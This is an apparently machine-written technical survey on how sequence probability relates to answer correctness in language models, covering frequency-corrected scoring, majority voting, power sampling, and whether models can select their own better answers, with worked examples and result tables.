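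*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a test of newer models that used greedy decoding rather than a search for the mode. Post-trained models often got stuck in loops when they had to continue raw text. In 99–100% of the outputs from Google's Gemma models and 51% of those from Qwen3-4B, more than half of the four-token sequences were repeats. The problem nearly disappeared when the researchers put the same kind of text inside the normal chat format. In the text they kept for their experiments, at most 0.4% of the post-trained models' outputs were degenerate, compared with 31% for a base model. So an assistant that works well with greedy decoding in ordinary use can still fail badly outside it.

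Post-training also changes which probability is relevant. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, studied models trained on human preferences. In this training, a separate reward model gives each answer a score $r(a)$, and the ideal result is

$$P_{\text{after}}(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{before}}(a \mid q)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how far the training can move the model and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In a large collection of samples from the trained model, the average of $\log P_{\text{after}}$ is close to a constant, namely minus the entropy. The averages of $\log P_{\text{before}}$ and $r/\beta$ must therefore also add up to roughly a constant, and a collection with a higher average reward will have a lower average probability under the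 old model. Tan and colleagues found this trade-off in openly available models too. It shows that a base model's probabilities can be a poor guide to the quality of an assistant's answers. It doesn't show that the assistant's own probabilities are a poor guide, and "quality" here means the reward model's score.

No one seems to have published an exact search for a current assistant's most probable output. For a model that thinks before answering, the target of such a search is also unclear, because the most probable combination of thinking and answer may not contain the answer that is most probable overall.

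### Right answers with rare names

Even a short correct answer can have a low probability because people rarely say it. Rodriguez and colleagues ask for the name of a sudden blockage of the heart's blood supply. Suppose a model gives "heart attack" a probability of 0.80, "stroke" 0.12 and "myocardial infarction", the medical term for a heart attack, 0.05. The wrong answer, "stroke", then ranks above "myocardial infarction", although the model puts 85% of its probability on the right condition. Ari Holtzman and colleagues named this effect *surface form competition* in 2021. Different wordings of the same answer compete for probability, and so do different correct answers.

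One remedy is to take an answer's probability when someone asks for a correct answer and divide it by its probability when someone asks for a wrong one. A common word should have an advantage in both cases, so the division should remove much of that advantage. Rodriguez and colleagues prove a precise version of this for an idealized agent.

The agent is unsure which answers are correct, but its beliefs are consistent. Let $V(a)$ be the probability it gives to $a$ being correct, $G(a)$ the probability that it answers $a$ when asked for a correct answer, and $W(a)$ the probability that it answers $a$ when asked for a wrong one. It never gives an answer that it believes doesn't fit the request. It can therefore only say "helium" as a correct answer in cases where it believes helium is correct. If $s(a)$ is the average chance of it choosing $a$ in those cases, then

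$$G(a) = V(a)\, s(a)$$

Similarly, if $s'(a)$ is the average chance of it choosing $a$ as a wrong answer in cases where it believes $a$ is wrong, then

$$W(a) = \bigl(1 - V(a)\bigr)\, s'(a)$$

Dividing one equation by the other and rearranging gives the theorem:

$$\frac{V(a)}{1 - V(a)} = \frac{G(a)}{W(a)} \cdot r(a), \qquad r(a) = \frac{s'(a)}{s(a)}$$

The left side is the validator's odds that the answer is correct. The proof assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that there are finitely many possible answers, and that the agent is never completely certain about any answer. It also assumes that the agent uses the same beliefs for answering and for checking, though real models often don't.

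Nobody can observe $r(a)$, so Rodriguez and colleagues assume it is 1. Under this assumption, an agent that believes a word is wrong and is asked for a wrong answer chooses that word with the same probability as if it believed the word was correct and was asked for a correct answer. Suppose, with invented numbers that satisfy this assumption, that the agent in their noble-gas question chooses helium with probability 0.40 when it fits the request, oganesson with probability 0.002 when it fits, and hydrogen, which is not a noble gas, with probability 0.10 when it fits.

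| Answer | V | V/(1 − V) | G | W | G/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.99 | 99 | 0.396 | 0.004 | 99 |
| Oganesson | 0.95 | 19 | 0.0019 | 0.0001 | 19 |
| Hydrogen (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.05 |

The raw generator score $G$ ranks hydrogen above oganesson. The corrected score $G/W$ puts oganesson far ahead, in agreement with the validator.

In reality $r$ is probably well below 1 for this question, because there are only seven noble gases but countless wrong answers. This doesn't affect the ranking as long as $r$ is about the same for every answer. If every $W$ in the table were ten times smaller, every ratio would be ten times larger and the order would stay the same. The correction fails when $r$ differs a lot between answers. This seems more likely for long texts, where small differences at each token multiply.

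### What the correction achieves

With a real model, $G$ and $W$ come from separate prompts, and the corrected score is the logarithm of $G$ minus the logarithm of $W$. Rodriguez and colleagues also tested a simpler version, which replaces $W$ with the probability of the answer when the prompt contains no question. They tested the scores on following detailed writing instructions, writing short Python programs, and naming members of a category such as furniture. The table shows how often each score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one before any additional training. Chance is 50%.

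| Task | Raw score | Corrected with wrong-answer prompt | Corrected with no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 57.5% | 64.5% | 81.0% |
| Programs | 65.7% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| Categories | 66.9% | 81.2% | 77.7% |

Both corrections helped on every task, though neither was better than the other on all of them. Agreement with the validator improved in five of the six cases. For programs, the no-question version lowered the correlation between the two scores from 0.34 to 0.22.

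The researchers trained models on the corrected score, using a method they call FLORA. It takes two answers to the same prompt and raises the corrected score of the one the validator rates higher, relative to the other answer's score. It also trains on labeled answers and leaves out labeled pairs where the validator's ratings conflict with the labels. The next table compares FLORA with ordinary fine-tuning on labeled answers and with RankAlign, an earlier method that matches generator and validator scores without correcting for frequency during training. All figures use the better of the two corrections for each task at test time.

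| Task and model | Untrained | Fine-tuning | RankAlign | FLORA (better version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma 2 9B | 78.2% | 74.4% | 74.9% | **85.1%** |
| Instructions, Qwen 3.5 9B | 69.3% | 73.1% | 75.4% | **79.6%** |
| Programs, Gemma 4 31B | 72.9% | 84.5% | 86.9% | **94.2%** |
| Programs, Qwen 3.5 9B | 65.7% | **94.1%** | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| Categories, Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 88.1% | 91.6% | **92.5%** |
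| Categories, Qwen 3.5 9B | 73.5% | 82.6% | **88.2%** | **88.2%** |

FLORA did best in four of the six settings and tied in one. Removing the correction from its training lowered the result by 6.6 points on instructions, 6.3 on programs and 1.6 on categories. But the table shows the better of two FLORA versions in each row. With Gemma 2, the other version scored 60.8% on instructions, well below the untrained model.

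The program results are also hard to interpret. To create correct but unlikely answers, the researchers changed the variable names in all the correct programs to capital letters. If they also did this in the training set, as their description suggests, a model could improve its ranking just by learning to prefer capitals. That might be why ordinary fine-tuning did so well with Qwen.

All these tests ranked fixed sets of answers, many written by other models. Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that the training improves the answers a model gives under greedy decoding, so its effect on default outputs is unknown.

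Still, the untrained results support the view that a low generator score doesn't necessarily mean the model treats an answer as wrong. The score may be low because the answer is long, has many good alternatives or uses an uncommon name. Asking for a wrong answer can help distinguish such answers from ones the model treats as wrong. In the noble-gas example, hydrogen becomes 19 times more probable when the request is for a wrong answer, while oganesson becomes 19 times less probable.

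## When a more probable answer is more likely to be right

For many questions, what matters is the final answer rather than the text around it. Several different texts can reach the same final answer $y$, so the probability of the answer is the sum of theirs:

$$P(y \mid q) = \sum_{a \text{ ending in } y} P(a \mid q)$$

Suppose a model is solving a math problem. One wrong solution has a probability of 0.10. Ten correct solutions, which differ in wording or method but end in the same number, have 0.04 each. The remaining 0.50 is split evenly among 500 other texts, each ending in a different wrong number. The mode is the wrong solution, because it is two and a half times as probable as any single correct one. But the correct number has a total probability of 0.40, four times that of the next most probable answer.

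A search for the most probable text would therefore get this problem wrong every time, while a single sample gets it right 40% of the time. Taking the most common final answer from 16 samples gets it right about 95% of the time.

### Majority voting

This method is called majority voting or *self-consistency*, although the winning answer doesn't need more than half of the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early result for PaLM-540B, a Google model. Its score on grade-school math problems rose from 56.5% with one line of reasoning to 74.4% with a vote over the answers from 40. According to the guide, the correct answer can still win the vote when the model reaches it only 30% of the time, if the wrong answers are scattered.

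More votes make the result more reliable only in the sense that it settles on the model's most frequent answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over $K$ independent samples returns that answer with a probability of at least

$$1 - (M-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

where $M$ is the number of possible answers and $\gamma$ is the leading answer's margin in probability over the runner-up. (The bound is loose. In the example, it guarantees 95% only from 205 samples.) Nothing in the formula depends on which answer is true. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.4 and the right one 0.3, a single sample is right 30% of the time and a large vote almost never.

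When a model answers the same question several times, a wrong answer fairly often gets more votes than the right one. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), where each model answered every problem nine times, this happened on 28.4% of the problems with GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The problem is worse on harder questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and found that voting hurt on 56.6% of them for one family of small models and 65.7% for another. The second family was close to chance to begin with, so the first figure is more informative. Using the level of agreement to decide when to vote hardly changed accuracy.

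Reasoning may make this problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. Two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. This also held in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong in both modes. On questions with open-ended answers, the models gave 43–65% as many distinct answers with reasoning on as with it off. Agreement between samples is therefore weaker evidence of correctness for a reasoning model than the scattered-errors argument implies.

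### Four ways to compare probability with correctness

Voting uses the probability of an answer. In the broadest study so far of whether the probability of a single text also indicates whether it is correct, Zenn and Geiping found that this depends on which texts are compared. They tested 14 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families, half base models and half post-trained, with at most about 8 billion parameters. The six benchmarks covered competition math (MATH500), science (GPQA), general exam questions (MMLU), medicine (MedQA), programming (HumanEval) and following instructions (IFEval), with up to 500 prompts each.

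They used eight decoding methods. Four change how the model chooses each token: low temperature, top-p sampling and two other ways of discarding improbable tokens. Two look for the most probable text, one with beam search and the other by drawing up to 32 samples and keeping the most probable. The last two are versions of power sampling, which favors texts that are probable as a whole.

| What changes | What stays the same | Does higher probability go with correctness? |
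|---|---|---|
| The question | Model, benchmark, method | Usually, most strongly in competition math |
| A method's settings | Model, benchmark, method | As often negatively as positively |
| The method | Model, benchmark | Not reliably |
| The sample | Model, question, settings | Not on average, except in competition math |

The first and last rows can both be true. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times, with log-probabilities around −5, and is right nine times. It then answers a hard question ten times, with log-probabilities around −40, and is right once. Across all 20 answers, probability predicts correctness very well, but within each question it might not predict correctness at all. A high generator score can therefore indicate that a question is easy for the model without helping a user choose between two answers to it.

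Across questions, the strength of the relationship between an answer's probability and its correctness depended on the benchmark and the model, but hardly on the decoding method. Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers into ten equal groups by probability and correlated the group averages, which removes noise and makes the relationship look stronger than it is for individual answers. Rank correlations on the individual answers showed the same pattern but were closer to zero. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens made little difference to these rank correlations.

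Instruction following was the exception. On IFEval, base models had negative and often large correlations, so their more probable responses were more likely to break the instructions. Post-trained models had small positive correlations. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base models had seen little instruction-following text, or that a likely continuation often ignores the formatting the prompt asks for. The second explanation fits a base model's training, which rewards typical text.

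The relationship was also stronger where the model was more accurate. The correlation between accuracy and the strength of the relationship was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. A model that trains on its own most probable answers may therefore need to be fairly good at the task already, or it will reinforce its mistakes.

Changing a method's settings almost always made the texts more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat plain low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks, even when the researchers picked each method's best setting after seeing the results.

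For the last comparison, they drew 32 low-temperature samples per question. The correlations between probability and correctness were spread evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. The correlations tended to be higher on questions the model usually got right, though with a lot of overlap. This explains why giving more probable samples more weight in a vote often did worse than counting all samples equally. Althoubi reports a similar failure for confidence weighting in general. None of 280 combinations of weighting method, benchmark and model beat plain voting after statistical correction. In one case, the log-probability of the answer predicted correctness with reasoning off and error with reasoning on.

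Zenn and Geiping ran their main tests with thinking turned off because they had to limit each response to 3,072 tokens. With thinking on, the models often ran out of tokens before answering, and accuracy fell on three of the six benchmarks. The results are therefore good evidence about small models that answer directly, but they provide little evidence about current assistants.

### Power sampling

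Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, had reported something that seems to conflict with these findings. They got large gains in accuracy from a base model just by favoring texts it already found probable. They sampled from the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each whole text to a power $\alpha$ and rescales:

$$P_\alpha(a \mid q) = \frac{P(a \mid q)^\alpha}{\sum_{a'} P(a' \mid q)^\alpha}$$

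With $\alpha = 1$ the distribution doesn't change, and as $\alpha$ grows the probability concentrates on the mode. Squaring the probabilities of the four World's Fair answers corresponds to $\alpha = 2$.

This differs from a temperature of $1/\alpha$ because of what happens to the possible continuations $c$ of a token $v$. Leaving out the rescaling, the weight of the token is

$$\text{power: } \sum_c P(v, c)^\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{low temperature: } \Bigl(\sum_c P(v, c)\Bigr)^\alpha$$

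Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of a token's possible continuations and then raises the sum to a power, so a token with many mediocre continuations can beat one with a single very probable continuation. Power sampling raises each continuation's probability to a power before adding them up, which gives more weight to the single very probable continuation.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) illustrates this with an invented model that has to add 2 and 2. The model starts by guessing with probability 0.6 or planning with probability 0.4. A guess is right 55% of the time and a plan 95% of the time, so ordinary sampling gives the right answer 71% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, the model guesses in 83.5% of runs, and accuracy rises only to 74%. Power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ favors the most probable whole text, which is the planned correct solution.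 That solution gets a probability of 0.55, and accuracy rises to 86%.

Nobody can compute the denominator of the power distribution, since it covers every possible text. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two probabilities. The model first writes a block of up to 192 tokens at low temperature. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on. The new text $x'$ replaces the old text $x$ with probability

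$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(x')^\alpha\, g(x \mid x')}{P(x)^\alpha\, g(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where $g(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of getting $x'$ by rewriting $x$. After ten attempts, the model goes on to the next block. For a typical math answer, this takes 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table gives their results with $\alpha = 4$, next to those of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, after training on math problems.

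| Test and model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | **78.5%** |
| Math, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | **74.0%** |
| Math, Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | **50.8%** | 40.6% |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9% | 51.2% | **57.3%** | 53.7% |
| Code, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9% | 52.4% | **62.2%** | 56.1% |
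| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 21.3% | 58.5% | **73.2%** | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning (GRPO) on math for the two Qwen models, without training or an answer key, though low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained in the first row. Its wins over GRPO on code are less meaningful, because GRPO trained only on math and made Phi worse at code.

The starting scores for code also look doubtful. Karan and Du list the same 32.9% for two different models. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.0% for Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sampling, 72.0% at low temperature and 76.2% with the Metropolis–Hastings sampler. By those numbers, power sampling gained 12 points on code rather than 29.

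### Why both results can be true

One identity explains much of the apparent conflict. Let $f(a)$ be any feature of a text, such as 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Raising $\alpha$ changes the log-probability of each text at a rate equal to $\log P(a \mid q)$ minus its current average. It follows that

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_\alpha\bigl(f,\ \log P\bigr)$$

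where both sides refer to the power distribution at the current $\alpha$. Accuracy on a question therefore rises with $\alpha$ exactly as long as the right texts have a higher average log-probability than the wrong ones. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) reaches the same condition from the theory of reinforcement learning, and its experiments on reasoning tasks agree with it.

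The covariance can change sign along the way. Here is what power sampling does to the math problem with one leading wrong solution:

| Share of samples | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten correct solutions | 40% | 60% | 39% | 20% |
| Leading wrong solution | 10% | 38% | 61% | 80% |
| 500 other wrong texts | 50% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At first, sharpening removes the scattered errors, which are much less probable than the correct solutions. Accuracy peaks at about 64% near $\alpha = 1.65$. More sharpening than that lowers accuracy, because the main remaining error is a wrong text that is more probable than any correct one.

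Zenn and Geiping measured their single-question correlations on samples drawn at a temperature of 0.25, which were already heavily sharpened. A correlation near zero among those samples suggests that further sharpening would not help much, but it doesn't show that the earlier sharpening was useless. Karan and Du got their largest gains over ordinary sampling, and their math accuracy changed little once $\alpha$ was above 2. Ji and colleagues got their best results with $\alpha$ at 4 or 5 and worse ones at 8.

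The two papers also agree about competition math. It was the only benchmark where Zenn and Geiping found a positive average correlation within questions, and in Karan and Du's tests, power sampling beat low temperature on it by 3 to 8 points. Whether power sampling beats low temperature on other benchmarks is still disputed, and the evidence is weak. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.9% with power sampling and 35.3% at low temperature, a difference of seven questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was three questions.

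### Faster samplers and what they do

Later work made power sampling much faster. Ji and colleagues estimate how promising each candidate continuation is by letting the model write a little further, which is up to ten times faster than Metropolis–Hastings. Azizi and colleagues write many candidates in parallel, and from time to time discard those with low weights and copy those with high ones. On math, this took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 18 to 28 times for Metropolis–Hastings. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrite only near tokens where the model is uncertain. Their method was up to 12.6 times faster, and had the best or joint best accuracy in 5 of 9 settings.

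These methods may work for a different reason than the one their designers give. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that none of the three samplers they examined gets close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In one run of the parallel method, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that the 64 candidates were worth only about 8 equally weighted ones, and the final candidates had just six different beginnings among them. A simpler method, which periodically kept the most probable unfinished texts and copied them, reproduced most of the gains.

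Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution more closely. This beat low temperature only when the model was already reasonably suited to the task, as we would expect from the covariance identity. It also seems to matter when the selection happens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.4% on math when Ji and colleagues picked the most probable of 32 finished answers, slightly below its score at low temperature, and 75.8% with their power sampler.

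In the same test, a majority vote over 16 samples scored 78.9%, ahead of both the power sampler and GRPO. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found that combining the two methods, by voting over power samples, lowered accuracy in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. The table above shows how this can happen. The correct number wins the vote at $\alpha = 1$ because ten moderately probable solutions support it, but the single wrong solution wins at $\alpha = 3$. Pass@k hardly reflects this drop, since a correct solution still turns up within a few tries.

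Yang and colleagues also note that the same $\alpha$ can change the probabilities slightly for one question and concentrate them on a few texts for another, depending on how far apart the log-probabilities are. They therefore use each text's rank among the samples for that question instead of its raw probability, and limit the bonus for the top ranks. This method did better than ordinary voting with the same number of samples.

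*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) proposes a more direct solution, which is to sharpen the probabilities of answers instead of texts. In the worked example, squaring the answer probabilities raises the correct number's probability from 40% to 94%, and $\alpha = 4$ raises it to 99.6%. The paper reports better results on math and code. But like voting, this method makes results worse whenever the model's most probable answer is wrong.

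### Training the gain into the default output

All these methods leave the model unchanged, so someone who asks once in the ordinary way gets no benefit. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues trained a model to give the improved answers directly (*Sharpen Without Search*, October 2026). For each training question, the model writes 16 candidate answers in parallel. A frozen copy of the original model scores them, and the power distribution turns these scores into weights. Training then makes the candidates with high weights more probable. The method uses no reference answers or other feedback on whether an answer is correct.

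On 250 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one answer and 79.2% when a sampler used 16 candidates. After training, it scored 78.4% with one answer, a gain 94% as large as the sampler's. Running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 points.

The gain from training also depended on temperature. In a separate test on 200 problems, training raised accuracy from 50.3% to 73.3% at a temperature of 1, but only from 70.1% to 78.5% at 0.25. Lowering the temperature without training could have produced much of the first gain. The share of problems solved at least once in four tries also rose, from 82.0% to 88.5% at a temperature of 1, so training did not just make the model repeat the same answers more often.

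Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues note that this Qwen model improves under many kinds of training, even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the results on other models are important. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 12.8 points on competition math at a temperature of 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 3.3, with a standard error of about 2.9. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL gained 4.4 points, even though it had already been trained with reinforcement learning and gained nothing from a lower temperature. Models trained only on math questions also did 3.5 to 5.3 points better on code, though one of the five intervals included zero.

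These models' default output was much worse than their own probabilities could support, and training improved it without an answer key. This should work only where probable texts tend to be right. Zenn and Geiping tried a simpler version, training base models on their own high-probability samples. It often helped on competition math but had mixed results on the other benchmarks.

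## Whether models pick out better answers than the one they gave

A model can rate its answers by judging them, as well as by their probability. If it judges well, it could improve on a single answer by writing several and keeping the best. On tasks with checkable answers, the models tested in 2024 usually gained little or nothing this way. Newer reasoning models judge mathematical proofs fairly well, but the main tests asked them to judge proofs rather than choose among their own answers.

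### Why judging might be easier than producing

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning as a network in which each point is an intermediate result and each link is a valid step. Producing a solution requires finding a path from the problem to the answer, while judging one only requires checking the links on a given path. If ten steps are possible at every point and the solution takes 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ paths to search but only 20 steps to check. Errors in checking can still add up over a long solution. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps would reject about a third of all valid 20-step solutions.

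Davidson and colleagues call this a computational gap. They distinguish it from factual gaps, where a model recognizes a fact it does not state, and aesthetic gaps, where it prefers writing it could not match. They relate computational gaps to the P versus NP question in computer science. A completed sudoku is quick to check, but nobody has found a fast method for solving very large ones or proved that none exists.

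Some tasks offer no such advantage. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging the plan may require answering complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about climate change.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a more general link between producing and judging. They imagine a test in which half of the items are valid texts from the training data and half are random draws from the set $E$ of plausible errors. They then turn the model's own probabilities into a classifier, which accepts a text if its probability is above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}$ is the chance that the model produces an error and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate, then

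$$\text{err} \ \geq\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $V$ is the set of valid texts, and $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives the accepted texts and their share of the training data. For a base model, $\delta$ should be small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the training data better.

The proof is short. Let $A$ be the set of accepted texts and $p$ the distribution of the training data. Since half of the items are errors and half are valid,

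$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|} + p(\text{not } A)$$

The first term is the share of errors that the classifier accepts. The model gives each of these errors a probability above $1/|E|$, so their combined probability is at least that share. The second term is the share of valid texts that the classifier rejects. The model's total probability for rejected texts is within $\delta$ of this share. No rejected text has a probability above $1/|E|$, so valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, and errors account for the rest. Adding the probabilities of the accepted and rejected errors gives the theorem.

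Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 60% of people and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for everyone else. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. The classifier accepts the right date for the people whose birthdays the model has learned and rejects every date for the others. It misclassifies 40% of the right dates and none of the wrong ones, for an average error rate of 20%. The model gives a wrong birthday 39.9% of the time.

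This makes judging look twice as easy, but part of the difference is that yes-or-no questions are much easier to guess. The classifier is also just the generator's score with a cutoff, so we can't infer from the theorem how accurate a model is when asked to judge an answer.

The theorem also doesn't show that a model can choose among its own answers. In the birthday example, the classifier is right 80% of the time but can't improve a single answer, because every sample is already correct for people the model knows, and every date has the same score for everyone else. The classifier could only help the model decide when to say "I don't know".

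### Several measures with one name

Researchers use the name *generation–verification gap* for different quantities. One is the gain from having a model choose among its own answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had a model write several answers and pick one, then subtracted the score of a random sample from the score of its pick. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had a model rate 128 of its answers to each question, then subtracted the accuracy of all the answers from the accuracy of those it rated highly. They also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts as 50% and a rise from 50% to 51% counts as 2%.

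Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the name for what selection fails to capture:

$$\text{gap} = \text{pass@}k - \text{success rate of selection}$$

A better judge makes the gain from choosing larger but makes this gap smaller.

Davidson and colleagues instead compare how often a model states the right answer with how often it correctly judges whether a supplied answer is right. They subtract from the second figure what a judge would score by always giving the more common verdict. If 90% of the supplied answers are right, a judge that always says yes scores 90%, so they count only accuracy above that. Many papers deal with the same problem by reporting *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which gives a judge that always says yes a score of 50%.

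These measures can disagree completely. Suppose a model answers 100 questions four times each. All four answers are right on 40 questions, two are right on another 40, and none is right on the last 20. A random sample is then right 60% of the time and pass@4 is 80%. Here is how four invented judges would do:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Balanced accuracy | Gain from choosing | Gap left to pass@4 |
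|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything and chooses at random | 60% | 50% | 0 | 20 points |
| Can tell only which questions are easy or impossible | 80% | 79% | 0 | 20 points |
| Accepts everything but scores right answers higher | 60% | 50% | 20 points | 0 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 20 points | 0 |

The judge in the second row accepts every answer to the easy questions, rejects every answer to the impossible ones and guesses at random on the rest. Its verdicts are right 20 percentage points more often than the model's answers, but they never help the model choose a better answer. Saunders and colleagues measured judging by selection partly for this reason. They wanted to know whether a model can tell apart two answers to the same question, and recognizing that a question is hard also raises a model's ordinary accuracy.

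Even a judge without this weakness helps less when right answers are rare. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones on every question. If 30% of the model's samples are right, 79% of the answers it accepts are right. If 1% of the samples are right, only 8% of the accepted answers are, because the judge accepts 11 wrong answers for every right one.

### Early results pointed both ways

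In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose answers and then estimate the probability that a given answer was true. These estimates helped predict whether the answers were correct, and they improved when the model was first shown several of its other samples. This was mainly evidence about verdicts on single answers, so it could partly reflect an ability to tell easy questions from hard ones.

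Saunders and colleagues directly tested whether models can pick the better of two answers. They trained five OpenAI models to do a task, to say whether an answer contained a flaw, and to write critiques describing the flaw. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a text, and people judged the results. The other tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, had answers that a program could check. For each task, the researchers compared an average answer with the one picked from a pair, using either the model's yes-or-no judgment or the severity of the flaws in its critiques.

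Both ways of choosing an answer beat picking one at random, except when a model couldn't do the task at all. The yes-or-no judgment did better than the critiques on summaries and on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about satisfying many conditions at once. The critiques did better on addition and on a reading-comprehension test. But a critique counted only if a person or a program had checked that it was valid, which gave that method some advantage.

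These are the clearest early gains from selection, but the models had learned to judge from labeled examples of good and flawed answers, so the gains include whatever they learned from those labels. For summaries, Saunders and colleagues note that a model might recognize a particular human labeler's writing style and guess that this person's answers tend to have flaws. It could then choose well without having found any flaw.

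Later work at OpenAI raised doubts about how well models distinguish good answers from bad ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, but performance improved smoothly with size. The programmers had been asked to use bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three tries, so these bugs were harder to spot than typical ones. The result is compatible with the 2022 findings but suggests that they depend on how easy the errors are to spot.

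Critiques did better in the same study. A critic model trained from the same starting point as ChatGPT found more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. The critic also reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers thought this of 6% of the answers rated flawless. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. The critic also reported imaginary bugs more often than people did.

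Two papers from 2023 are less favorable to models as judges. Peter West and colleagues found that models could match or beat people at producing answers but do worse than people on tests of understanding, such as picking the right answer from a list. Because this compares models with people, it doesn't show that a model judges answers worse than it produces them. The finding is also limited because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, the right answer on the list might never appear among the model's own samples.

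Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, then "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false. In their tests, GPT-4's answers and verdicts were consistent only 76% of the time. Rejecting a correct answer, as ChatGPT did, is clearly a fault. But a model has to reject some of its own answers to improve on them, so one that always agreed with itself would be useless for selecting better answers.

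### Choosing among a model's own samples

Jiang and colleagues ran the broadest early test of whether models can pick out their better answers. They tested 14 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, on grade-school math, trivia, instruction following and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Each model wrote several answers at a temperature of 0.7, then picked the best from a single prompt containing all of them, at a temperature of zero. The table shows the accuracy of a random sample, followed by the accuracy of the model's choice.

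| Model | Grade-school math | Trivia | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2% → 8.6% | 37.1% → 20.2% | 30.5% → 25.8% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 44.0% → 46.2% | 53.2% → **56.4%** | 28.9% → 29.4% |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5% → 36.6% | 47.8% → 46.2% | 48.6% → 49.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.3% → 76.4% | 67.1% → **69.2%** | 65.7% → 66.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% → 94.3% | 79.9% → 80.1% | 77.4% → 79.1% |

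The two bold figures are the only statistically significant gains among the 56 comparisons that Jiang and colleagues count, one of which they did not run. Some models did worse than a random choice, perhaps partly because a reply that didn't name one of the options received the score of the worst candidate.

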